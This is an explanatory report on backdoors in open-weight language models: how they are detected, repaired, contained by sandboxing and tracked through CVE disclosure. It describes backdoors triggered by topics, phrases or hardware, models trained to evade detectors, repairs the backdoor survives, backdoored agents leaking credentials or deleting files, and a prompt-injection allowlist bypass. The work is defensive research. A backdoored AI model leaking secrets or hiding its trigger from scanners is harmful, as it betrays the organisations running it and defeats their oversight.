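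Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on their poisoned models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows continuations that the model gives unusually high probability. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it, since poisoned models learn a new backdoor more easily than clean ones do.

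| Poisoned model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's rates do not match whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so Microsoft seems to have scored it on a slightly different set. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner scored similarly on two of the models. ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact reply to look for.

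The original BAIT study reported far better results. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) summarises it as a test of 153 models with an average score of 0.98. A score of 1 means that the detector ranks every backdoored model above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper describes ICLScan's original results as close to perfect. Both methods did worse when another team chose the models, and the same could happen to Microsoft's scanner, whose best-known results so far are on models that its own developers poisoned.

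Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Backdoors triggered by a topic

A trigger does not have to be a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen2.5 model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Users can express this obsession in many ways, so a scanner has no single phrase to recover.

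The team had this model generate 512 short pieces of text without a prompt, then used a language model to check whether any were related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor. This result casts doubt on the idea that poisoned models readily leak their triggers. However, the team sampled text in one simple way and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, which includes a chat-template opening, 510 decoding settings and later steps. The training also differed, because about 5% of the examples contained the Harry Potter trigger, in varied wording, while half of Microsoft's contained one identical string.

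Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a trusted reference model. They run both on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces. They then train the reference model until its activations match the suspect model's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. When they give both models new prompts, a large remaining difference in activations marks a subject that the suspect model handles unusually.

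The difference also shows up on prompts that are close to the trigger but don't activate it, so the method is useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The team sorted 5,180 test prompts into 518 groups by subject. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. In the garden centre's case, prompts about jam or breakfast might stand out even if nobody asked about marmalade.

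The team scored the rankings for eight backdoored models from 0 to 1, based on how near the top the relevant groups came. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. Using only one backdoor, they also tried training a model to evade the method by keeping its activations close to the reference. The backdoor then worked less than half the time at the mildest setting and between 13% and 35% of the time at the strongest.

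The method only ranks groups of prompts, so a person must still judge whether the model has a hidden behaviour. Some group will always rank first, even in a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. The test prompts also included a few groups that the researchers had placed near the triggers, which a real investigator could not do. The method works poorly for an arbitrary trigger, such as a secret string of characters, because nothing in an ordinary set of prompts resembles it.

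Its greatest practical weakness is that it needs a clean reference model closely related to the suspect model. When the team used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. But a closely related model might have inherited the same backdoor from a shared base model. The two would then probably respond to the trigger in the same way, leaving no difference to detect.

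The method also picked up politically sensitive Chinese topics when the team compared the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5. That group ranked first of the 518, and the same comparison between two versions of Llama 2 gave no such result. This suggests Qwen's later training changed how the model handles those topics. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the result does not show whether anyone intended the change, so it cannot support an accusation that Alibaba planted a backdoor.

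### Letting a model talk to itself

Both of these methods require access to the model's internals and some specialist skill. Hasan and Hossain tested a simpler method that needs only the model's answers. They enter an ordinary request, such as one for a joke or a coffee recipe, and feed each answer back as the next input. Over several rounds, the text drifts away from the request and towards the data used in fine-tuning, which may include the trigger.

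In one study, researchers planted backdoors from eleven categories of attack in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They ran 20 chains of up to ten steps on each model. The chains exposed backdoors in five of the six models, whereas repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 model-prompt pairs.

Only 23 of 120 chains found a backdoor, a recall per prompt of 19.2%. There were also two false alarms, so 92% of the alarms were correct. If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 chains would expose a backdoored model almost 99% of the time. However, no chain found the backdoor in one model in six, so the chains are not independent. The method does not work on some models, and running more chains on them may achieve nothing.

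When stopped after four steps, the test found the same five models with no false alarms. That takes 80 queries per model instead of 200, few enough for the garden centre to run. But the test works only if someone can recognise the bad output. Hasan and Hossain planted openly malicious strings, which are easy to recognise. A slightly insecure line of code or a subtle preference for one supplier could go unnoticed.

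### Adapters and edited neurons

An adapter is easier to examine than a whole model because it contains only the changes someone has made. In November 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike presented a two-stage pre-deployment test for models with backdoored adapters in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a separate test that never runs the model. It calculates statistics on the adapter's changes to the model's attention layers and compares them with those of adapters known to be clean. The researchers tried it on three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean adapters for each to establish what is normal and creating 100 poisoned ones. The test clearly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on all three.

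A hub could run such a test on every uploaded adapter, since the test needs neither the trigger nor much computing power. But the hub would first have to collect clean adapters for each base model, and somebody would have to vouch that they were clean. The researchers also trained the poisoned adapters themselves, so an attacker who knew about the test might be able to produce one with ordinary-looking statistics.

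Microsoft's Lazarus attack leaves different traces because it rewrites a few neurons without training. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for such edits. Without a clean copy for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. That false-positive rate would be a nuisance for an adopter checking one model and would make the detectors almost useless for searching an entire hub.

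### What an alarm or a clean result means

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as about 21% by the usual 95% standard. At a 21% rate, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance (0.79¹³) of raising no false alarms on 13 models.

Even a much better rate can produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how many public models have one. Suppose it is one in 1,000, and that a scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, the results would be:

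| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,087 | 98,913 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. With a false-positive rate of 21%, about 0.4% of flagged models would have one. If one model in 1,000 had edited neurons, just under 1% of the models flagged by the detectors of such edits would have them.

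A hub that removed every flagged model would therefore mostly punish innocent maintainers. Düzgün counted almost 3.3 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, and wrongly flagging 1% of them would lead to about 33,000 complaints, though many hold models that these scanners do not cover. A hub would do better to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. Microsoft's scanner makes this fairly easy because it reports a candidate trigger, which the hub or the publisher can test on new prompts.

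The likelihood that an alarm is correct also depends on where the model came from. Suppose an adopter has reason to think one in ten models from a certain kind of anonymous account is backdoored. With the same scanner, about 91% of the alarms on those models would be correct. Evidence about the publisher and the file's history therefore helps an adopter interpret a scan result.

A clean result lowers the risk of a backdoor but doesn't eliminate it. In the table, 12 of the 98,913 models that pass the scan have a backdoor, or about one in 8,200, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. That eightfold improvement depends on real backdoors resembling the ones in Microsoft's experiments. If half of them were of kinds that the scanner always misses, its detection rate would fall to 44%, and a clean result would cut the risk by less than half.

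The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the type of computer running the model rather than by anything the user types. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the same model can give slightly different results on each. The attack uses two adapters, one to amplify these differences and one to make the model misbehave when they match a chosen type of machine. It worked on Qwen3-4B across several kinds of hardware, including NVIDIA and Google chips, and made the model write code with security flaws on the target platform. An adopter that tests a model on an office workstation and then rents a different processor to serve customers could correctly find no problem in the test and still run a compromised model. Testing on the hardware that will run the model closes this gap.

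After a clean scan, an adopter can reasonably say that it looked for certain kinds of backdoor by a certain method and found none. It should record the scanner's version, the settings and the hardware, because "we scanned the model" could describe anything from 20 short chains to a full comparison with a trusted reference. A publisher or hub that advertises a model as "backdoor-free" based on such a scan is promising more than any of these tests can show.

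### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may find more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for a customer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. With a secret key, the company can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger, so the proof does not rule out tests that would take too long to be practical.

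Their most general theorem covers a customer who can query the model but not look inside it. The company adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the data and, if it finds one, changes the model's answer. Finding an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ would amount to forging a signature, so the customer cannot find one even if they can query both models. The theorem works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security already depends on.

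The same construction should work in principle on a language model that picks its next token in a predictable way, because such a model is much like a classifier with a very large number of categories. It would defeat Hasan and Hossain's chains and any other method that relies only on the model's answers. But adopters can look inside an open-weight model, where a component for checking signatures might be visible. The attacker also has to build the construction into the model, so it doesn't arise by accident from a few poisoned web pages.

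The theorem more relevant to open weights covers a customer who has the complete model and the training data. The company follows the official training method and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it, which still look random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is roughly the problem of telling truly random data from data with a faint hidden wave pattern.

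Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features, a simple kind of model with one layer of randomly chosen calculations that training never changes, followed by a layer that training adjusts. They also gave a similar result for simple random networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption. Today's language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights, so neither proof shows that Kimi K2.5 or a Qwen model could contain a backdoor that is invisible to someone with the weights.

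If the assumption holds, no efficient test can find every backdoor in every kind of model, even with access to the weights and training data. Someone might still prove that a test works for a particular design, such as the one behind current language models, but none of the scanners described here has such a proof. A law or contract that required an adopter to certify that a model has no backdoors would therefore require something nobody yet knows how to do. It could feasibly require the adopter to run a named test and disclose the result.

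## Limiting the harm from a model that cannot be fully verified

An adopter can reduce the risk of using a compromised model by comparing the chat template, verifying the signature and scanning the weights, but these checks cannot rule it out. The adopter can then try to repair the model, restrict what the model can access, or reject it.

Rejecting a model makes sense when a check has found something wrong and a substitute is available. It helps less when the adopter is only generally uncertain about the model, because the adopter could not fully verify the substitute either. Buying a hosted product doesn't avoid the problem, since Cursor's customers were using a version of Kimi K2.5 without knowing it. An adopter can also reject a model for one job and keep it for another.

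### Repairing the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, so researchers have tried more targeted repairs. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, blend the suspect model with a clean one. They take the base model from before the suspect training, fine-tune it on a small set of clean examples, and merge the two models weight by weight. In the simplest version:

merged weight = t × clean weight + (1 − t) × suspect weight

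Here t is a number between 0 and 1. Blending weakens the backdoor because only the suspect model has learned it, but keeps most of the ability to do the ordinary task because both models have learned that. Lethe uses a variant of this formula and adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a trigger.

One attack made Llama-2 mislabel the emotion in a message whenever several trigger words appeared together. It worked every time before the repair and 3.1% of the time afterwards. Merging alone cut the rate to 12.9%, while the definitions alone cut it only to 98.2%. The repair was less effective against a trigger that builds up over several turns of conversation, reducing that attack's success rate from 75% to 16% on a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters.

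Training took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with over 150 for ordinary fine-tuning. The repair usually reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points, but in one test the DeepSeek model's score on ordinary prompts fell from 93% to 79%. The repair also requires a clean base model and some clean training data. An organisation that sent a trusted model to a contractor for fine-tuning would have both, but an adopter that suspected Moonshot of planting a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 would have no trusted base model, because the earlier version is also Moonshot's.

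Another approach is to plant a second backdoor and then train the model to resist it, which can weaken the unknown backdoor too. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained a suspect model to respond to a trigger they had chosen, then trained it to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger. They expected this to work because different triggers had caused similar changes in the model's activations. With the unknown backdoors triggered, Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% to 93% of harmful requests before the repair and 1% to 7% after it. Quantising the weights to 4-bit precision instead left the rate at 69% to 88%, so adopters should not expect quantisation to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% with a similar method.

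Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wanted the model to do. Planting and then removing a backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that bypassed refusals. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success without knowing the attacker's goal. They tested an 8-billion-parameter agent with backdoors that made it take actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Planting a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the planted action. Removing the planted backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The original and planted backdoors all misused an agent's tools, which may explain why the method worked even when their actions differed.

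Pruning disables the neurons that a backdoor relies on. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for a short string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless, then weaken the neurons that react to it. Across six models, this cut attack success rates by more than 95% in relative terms, while altering 0.1% of the neurons and keeping about 97% of the models' performance on ordinary tests. But the method targets backdoors that bypass refusals, so it could easily miss one that makes a coding agent leak a password.

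### Whether a repair has worked

Researchers can measure these success rates because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. An adopter facing an unknown backdoor cannot measure its success rate before or after a repair.

Confirming that a planted backdoor is gone does not show that the original backdoor is gone too. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a test on a retriever, a model that chooses documents for an agent to read. The planted backdoor worked 100% of the time after planting and never after removal, but the original survived. The researchers adapted the method from one for image models, so a version made for retrievers might do better.

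Even a repair that stops the attack may leave part of the backdoor behind. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, repaired backdoored adapters until the attack always failed, then trained them on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack worked 92% to 100% of the time with most of the repair methods they tested. A clean base model learned the same backdoor after two passes, so the repaired adapters relearned it only slightly sooner. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar return of the backdoor in models that process images as well as text, after as few as 50 poisoned examples.

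Both experiments required a fresh attack, so they don't show that the repaired models were dangerous without one. The risk is greater for an adopter that keeps training its model on customers' messages or public code, where an attacker could insert a few examples. If the suspect part is an adapter, the adopter can avoid these problems by deleting it.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which proposes its own method for repairing backdoored models, concludes that current defences have not removed backdoors consistently across models and attacks. Repairing a model also changes its weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and the publisher's test results may no longer apply. An adopter that cannot replace a model may still benefit from repairing it, but should not give it more access because it has been repaired.

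### Safeguards outside the model

Restricting a model helps even if no one has found the backdoor, or if the cause is instead an altered template, a stranger's email or an honest mistake. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that security depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions, guardrails and logs. That fits CAISI's finding that closed models with outside safeguards resisted hijacking longest.

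| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model only the data and credentials its task needs | Theft or misuse of everything else | Misuse of what the task does need |
| Blocking outgoing connections | Sending data to an attacker or downloading malware | Damage inside the system, and leaks through permitted sites or the model's own replies |
| Human approval for consequential actions | Payments, deletions and messages that look wrong | Harmful actions that look normal, and approvals given without reading |
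| Review of generated code | Flaws that a reviewer or code-analysis program recognises | Subtle flaws, and commands the agent runs before the review |
| Logs that identify the exact model version | Nothing directly, but they show which outputs a flaw affected | The harm itself |
| A tested way to switch models | Continued use of a model with a known flaw | Harm already done, and flaws the replacement shares |

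How well these safeguards work depends on how the adopter sets them up. An agent often needs some internet access, such as to download software libraries, so adopters permit a list of sites and block the rest. The security blog Embrace The Red found in *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* that a ready-made list in OpenAI's coding agent was too broad, because attackers could set up their own resources on permitted domains. The blog reported this to OpenAI on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report the same day as "Not Applicable".

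Human approval can fail if the person sees only part of what the agent does. A customer who approved the purchase in Fogel and colleagues' mock store would have seen nothing wrong, although the agent had also leaked the card details. Blocking connections to unknown servers would have stopped that leak.

A useful log records hashes of the weights, adapter, tokenizer, settings and chat template, along with the version of the software that ran them. The model's name is not enough, because the files under that name can change. Mir2k, for example, changed its templates days after the first upload. The adopter should also keep the log where the agent cannot edit or delete it.

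Splunk's *Beyond Open Weights* argues that organisations should be able to change models routinely. Switching helps only if the replacement doesn't share the flaw. Moving from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 would not remove a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, because Cursor built both on that model.

### The same compromised model in two jobs

The security firm ProjectDiscovery built a backdoor into a small open model using public training data and rented hardware. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that the model, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, leaked a project's credentials when its trigger appeared.

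Suppose the garden centre downloads a similar model, and the trigger is a phrase in a supplier's catalogue. The centre first uses the model to summarise catalogues on a computer with no network connection. The model can read copies of the catalogues and produce text, but no software runs any commands it writes. When the trigger appears, the model has no credentials to reveal and cannot send data anywhere. The worst likely result is a false summary that leads someone to order the wrong compost, and staff can prevent that by checking the original catalogue before ordering.

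The garden centre then uses the same model as a coding agent to maintain its website. The agent can run commands, connect to the internet and use the key to the customer database. When it reads the catalogue to update the product pages, it encounters the trigger and sends the key to the attacker. The attacker could keep using the key until someone cancelled it, even if the garden centre deleted the model.

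A more careful technician would give the coding agent a separate machine, a test database of invented customers and no outgoing connections. When the trigger appears, the agent tries to send a key that opens nothing valuable, the connection fails, and the log records the attempt. The agent could still delete its working files, but the technician could restore them from a backup. It could also add a security flaw to the website, which a person would have to catch before the code went live.

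The weights are identical in each case, so they are equally likely to contain a backdoor. In the earlier example, a clean scan made a backdoor about eight times less likely. If the agent never receives the real database key, it cannot steal it, even if the model has a backdoor that no scanner can find.

### Guidance and actual practice

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models, and Scovetta (2026) introduced this guidance in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Markovic, the guidance sorts the risks into 30 types and recommends that adopters "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking a model's signature before testing it. If a model has no signature, the adopter should record its integrity as an open risk. That would apply to most GGUF files that people download.

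Both companies release models, so they benefit from guidance that assigns much of the work to adopters. Their reasoning is still sound, because a publisher cannot enforce safeguards on a copy that someone else runs. The law firm Cooley, which has no models of its own, gives similar advice in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), recommending human review, documentation and technical checks of what a model produces.

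There is much less evidence about what adopters do. Maor (2026) says in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations are not addressing the risks, but this is a broad judgement, not a measured rate. ProjectDiscovery's researchers, who demonstrated a backdoor attack, wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" a backdoor like theirs, but they did not survey companies' defences.

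One safeguard is being able to switch models. DoorDash told the chairmen of the House inquiry how long it would need to replace its Chinese models, so it had evidently thought about switching. But the estimate doesn't establish that DoorDash had tested a switch, and one company's answer isn't enough to judge what is typical.

### Whether small organisations can afford this

A small organisation with no security team may be unable to afford all these measures, especially repairs, which take specialist skill and may not work. It has less reason to skip restrictions. The garden centre, for example, can keep the database key away from its model without buying anything.

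Human approval takes staff time, but less in a small organisation. If the garden centre's model drafts 80 emails a day and someone spends 30 seconds checking each one, the work takes 40 minutes. Airbnb's model handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, which would take about 667 hours to check at the same speed. A company that size would have to reserve approval for a few consequential actions, such as large refunds.

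Restrictions can also make a model less useful. An assistant with no access to orders cannot tell a customer when a delivery will arrive. The garden centre could use ordinary software to confirm who the customer is and pass only that customer's order to the model. A hijacked assistant might then misstate one delivery date but could not copy the whole database.

Some jobs need broad access and more supervision than a small organisation can provide. The garden centre can leave those jobs to people or pay for a hosted service, which often includes guardrails and security monitoring. If it chose a hosted service, it would have to rely on the provider to disclose which model the service used and to act when somebody found a flaw.

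## Reporting and correcting a flaw after release

An organisation that runs a downloaded model itself has no provider to fix it. When someone discovers a flaw, the organisation has to hear about it, work out whether its own copy is affected, and find a corrected version. The software industry's system for this relies on version numbers and records of who uses what, which are often missing for open-weight models.

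### How a software flaw reaches its users

*The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) describes how software flaws are usually reported and catalogued. Whoever finds a flaw reports it to the developers, who confirm it and establish which versions contain it. The finder often waits to publish the details until a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A numbering authority, often the software's own maker, then gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Other databases add a severity score and list the affected versions, which a company's scanner compares with the software the company has installed.

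Patrick Peng reported the template bug in llama-cpp-python, which was assigned the identifier CVE-2024-34359 and fixed in version 0.2.72. Anyone using the package could look up the identifier and see which version to install.

Even for software, the system has gaps. Mandl and Mandl list three names that databases and files use for one version of Log4j, a logging library that had a serious flaw in 2021. A scanner that fails to match the names will miss the flaw. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports about Python packages, which found that the flaws often took more than three years to surface and that over half had no fix when they became public.

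### Why weights are harder to correct

Suppose the garden centre's technician notices the remarks about penguins in a volunteer's GGUF conversion of a Qwen model. The technician could tell the volunteer, Alibaba or Hugging Face, but doesn't know which of them can fix the problem.

| Step | Bug in llama-cpp-python | Backdoor in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | To the library's developers | To the publisher, maintainer or hub, depending on where the backdoor entered |
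| Confirm | Developers run a malicious template | Someone reproduces the behaviour and rules out the other files |
| Warn | A CVE entry lists the affected versions | Someone has to trace the copies and descendants |
| Fix | Developers change the code that runs templates | The publisher retrains or repairs the weights |
| Deliver | Users install version 0.2.72 | Maintainers convert or fine-tune again, and adopters replace their copies |

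The flaw can be hard to confirm because a model may misbehave in only some of its answers. Hu and colleagues, for instance, gave their poisoned agents 32 tries at each prompt. A publisher that tried a prompt only once could see nothing wrong and dismiss a correct report. The technician should therefore send the file hashes, the settings, the number of attempts, and how many of them produced the penguins.

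A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but a backdoor in a model's weights has no such lines to change. The publisher has to either find the poisoned examples and retrain the model without them, or try a repair that may leave part of the backdoor in place. Either method can change the model's other behaviour, so the publisher also has to repeat its tests.

Correcting a model's weights would not automatically correct the models derived from it. If Moonshot corrected Kimi K2.5, Unsloth and NVIDIA would have to convert it again. Cursor would have much more work to do, because it built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 extensively. It would have to repeat that training on the corrected weights or find a way to transfer the changes. By contrast, a developer who uses a flawed software library can usually replace it without rebuilding the rest of the product.

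The people who need the warning are also hard to find. A scanner can recognise the file "log4j-core-2.14.1.jar" by its name and version, but models are harder to trace. Converting a model to another file format changes its hash and often its name, and a fine-tuned model may have a new name unrelated to its parent's. Hugging Face could put a warning on the original model's page and on every page that names it as a parent, but the warning wouldn't reach people who use undeclared descendants or who never return to the site.

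### Whether weights can have a CVE number

The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Numbering authorities must not accept or refuse a case solely because it involves AI, so the rules do not exclude model weights.

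Under the rules, a numbering authority may count a malicious modification to a product, such as an added backdoor, as a vulnerability, but it must not count general-purpose malicious code. A secretly altered copy of a reputable model could therefore qualify, while the fake Qwen2 packages that contained only a mining script probably could not. Backdoors that researchers plant for study don't qualify either. An authority that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number. A flaw does not need a fix to receive one.

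Existing vulnerability entries mostly concern the software around models. Shifat and colleagues examined 295 advisories that mention language-model components, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. One describes a template flaw in spacy-llm that lets an attacker run code, and another describes unsafe data loading in vLLM, a program that runs models. GitHub organises these advisories by software package, so the study cannot rule out that some model's weights have had a CVE number. The advisories also have no field for whether a language model was involved, so the researchers had to sort the 133 affected packages by hand.

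A vulnerability entry can name an application even when the attack works by manipulating a model. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, which companies use to manage code. Prompt injection is the technique behind agent hijacking. The entry lists GitLab versions, and administrators could remove the flaw by installing 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2, depending on their release series.

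The programme has been working on guidance for such cases. In January 2025, its board heard that a working group was still clarifying the programme's position on AI (CVE Board, 2025). By October, the group had drafted a playbook and told the board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVE numbers to model weights. It argues that a CVE number is useful only if it identifies a fault in a particular model and helps users correct it. Every model can be manipulated to some degree, so an entry recording this for one model would add little. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because people can track those specific weights. Even then, it thinks checking where data and models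 came from is often better.

NVIDIA's argument works well for weaknesses that nearly all models share, but less so for large differences between models, such as the gap in resistance to hijacking that CAISI found between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American frontier models. An adopter could respond to that gap by choosing another model. But there is no clear point at which a model becomes easy enough to hijack to count as vulnerable, so a catalogue of numbered flaws is a poor place to record such differences. Published test results for each version would be better, with CVE numbers reserved for backdoors and other specific faults.

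Under the rules, products should share one number for a flaw only if they share the vulnerable code. The rules do not specify how this applies to a fine-tuned model, whose weights all differ slightly from its parent's. A single number would make the flaw easier to trace, but someone would have to test each descendant, since further training sometimes weakens a backdoor. An entry for a flaw in Kimi K2.5 could list its descendant Composer 2 as "unknown" until Cursor had tested it.

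### The replies from Hugging Face and LM Studio

Fogel and colleagues reported their chat-template attack to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. Hugging Face asked for more information on 11 June, and the researchers explained the same day how the site's own pages helped an attacker. A repository often contains several GGUF versions of one model, but Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first file (Fogel, 2025, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*). An attacker could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in a smaller version, so a user could read the displayed template, find nothing wrong, and then download a file with the altered one.

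On 13 June Hugging Face decided that this was a matter of how its site displays templates and not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate changes but said it would consider the issue in future versions of the site. The researchers contacted LM Studio on 20 June, and it replied the same day that reviewing models was up to users.

Together, the two replies left users no easy way to check the template they would run. LM Studio left the review to users, but its model browser didn't show them the template, and its software loaded it automatically. Users who checked on Hugging Face could see the template from a different file. They could do the review LM Studio asked for and still run the altered template, unless they knew how to extract it from the file they had downloaded.

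Judging whether each template is malicious would give Hugging Face many false alarms, but fixing the display would be much easier. The site could compare the templates within a repository and show a notice when they differ, without deciding whether anyone meant harm. LM Studio could show users the template before loading it. The display problem is real, though Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, benefits from publicity about it because it sells a product that detects malicious templates.

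Fogel and colleagues report that neither company had committed to a remedy by the 2026 version of their paper. Hugging Face did disable the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026. That was a response to those particular uploads, whereas the original report concerned how the site handles templates in general.

Under the current CVE rules, a flaw can still receive a number after a company's refusal. The numbering authority with the closest connection to the product gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must have another authority assign the number. Researchers could use this route for the display problem, which has been public since July 2025. A number would help users find and discuss the problem,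 but it would not oblige Hugging Face to change its site.

### Security contacts, bounties and abandoned models

NVIDIA invites reports of security vulnerabilities in any of its products, through a form or by email. It is unclear whether that covers its quantised copy of Kimi K2.5, since NVIDIA disclaims the underlying model. NVIDIA would be the right company to contact about a fault in the quantisation, but only Moonshot could retrain the original.

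Some companies also pay bounties to people who report flaws. The GitLab flaw came in through GitLab's bounty programme, which shows that such programmes can cover AI features in applications. Finders may have less success when a flaw depends on both the model and the software around it. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece in Security Boulevard, says researchers at the author's company reported flaws in several AI tools. Vendors "almost universally" rejected the reports, saying that they were responsible for the model and that problems such as prompt injection were out of scope. The piece names no vendors and gives no count of reports, so it is weak evidence of how common such rejections are. NVIDIA takes nearly the opposite position from these vendors and places such flaws in the application. If a publisher and an application maker each took the position that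 suited it, neither would accept the report.

A volunteer maintainer may offer no security contact and may lose interest. If the publisher later corrects its weights or template, the volunteer's GGUF file may remain uncorrected. Under the CVE rules, numbering authorities should still assign IDs to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, and must tag them "unsupported-when-assigned". Abandonment does not itself count as a flaw, so a model can go unmaintained for years without a CVE entry.

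If a volunteer abandons a conversion, adopters can convert the publisher's corrected weights themselves or find another maintainer. An abandoned fine-tuned model is harder to replace because the volunteer may have the only copy of the training data. If the volunteer deletes their account, someone else could also re-register the name, and adopters still waiting for an update could download that person's files.

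### Proposals for model advisories

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for a catalogue of AI security risks with its own identifiers. The company argues that the CVE programme has left out harmful items such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The current rules are less strict than this suggests, because they allow CVE identifiers for products that someone has tampered with. But they are a poor fit for poisoned datasets and models built to be malicious, so a separate catalogue could still cover these cases.

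A useful advisory about a model would list the hashes of the affected weights and the known conversions and descendants. It would also state how often the behaviour appeared in testing and what adopters should do until there is a fix. The hardest decision would be whether to publish a backdoor's trigger. Adopters could use it to test their copies and block it in incoming text, but attackers could use it against every copy still running. Software developers can limit this danger by keeping details private until users have had time to update. Waiting would not remove the danger with open weights, because some copies may never be updated. One compromise would be to give the trigger first to hubs and known adopters, though this would leave out organisations like the garden centre, which nobody knows to contact.

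Someone would also have to catalogue and assess the reported flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that new CVE entries averaged 174 a day early in 2026, up from 132 in 2025. NIST, which adds severity scores and other details to the entries, has fallen behind. Computer Weekly reports that NIST moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category and will process them only if they meet new priorities.

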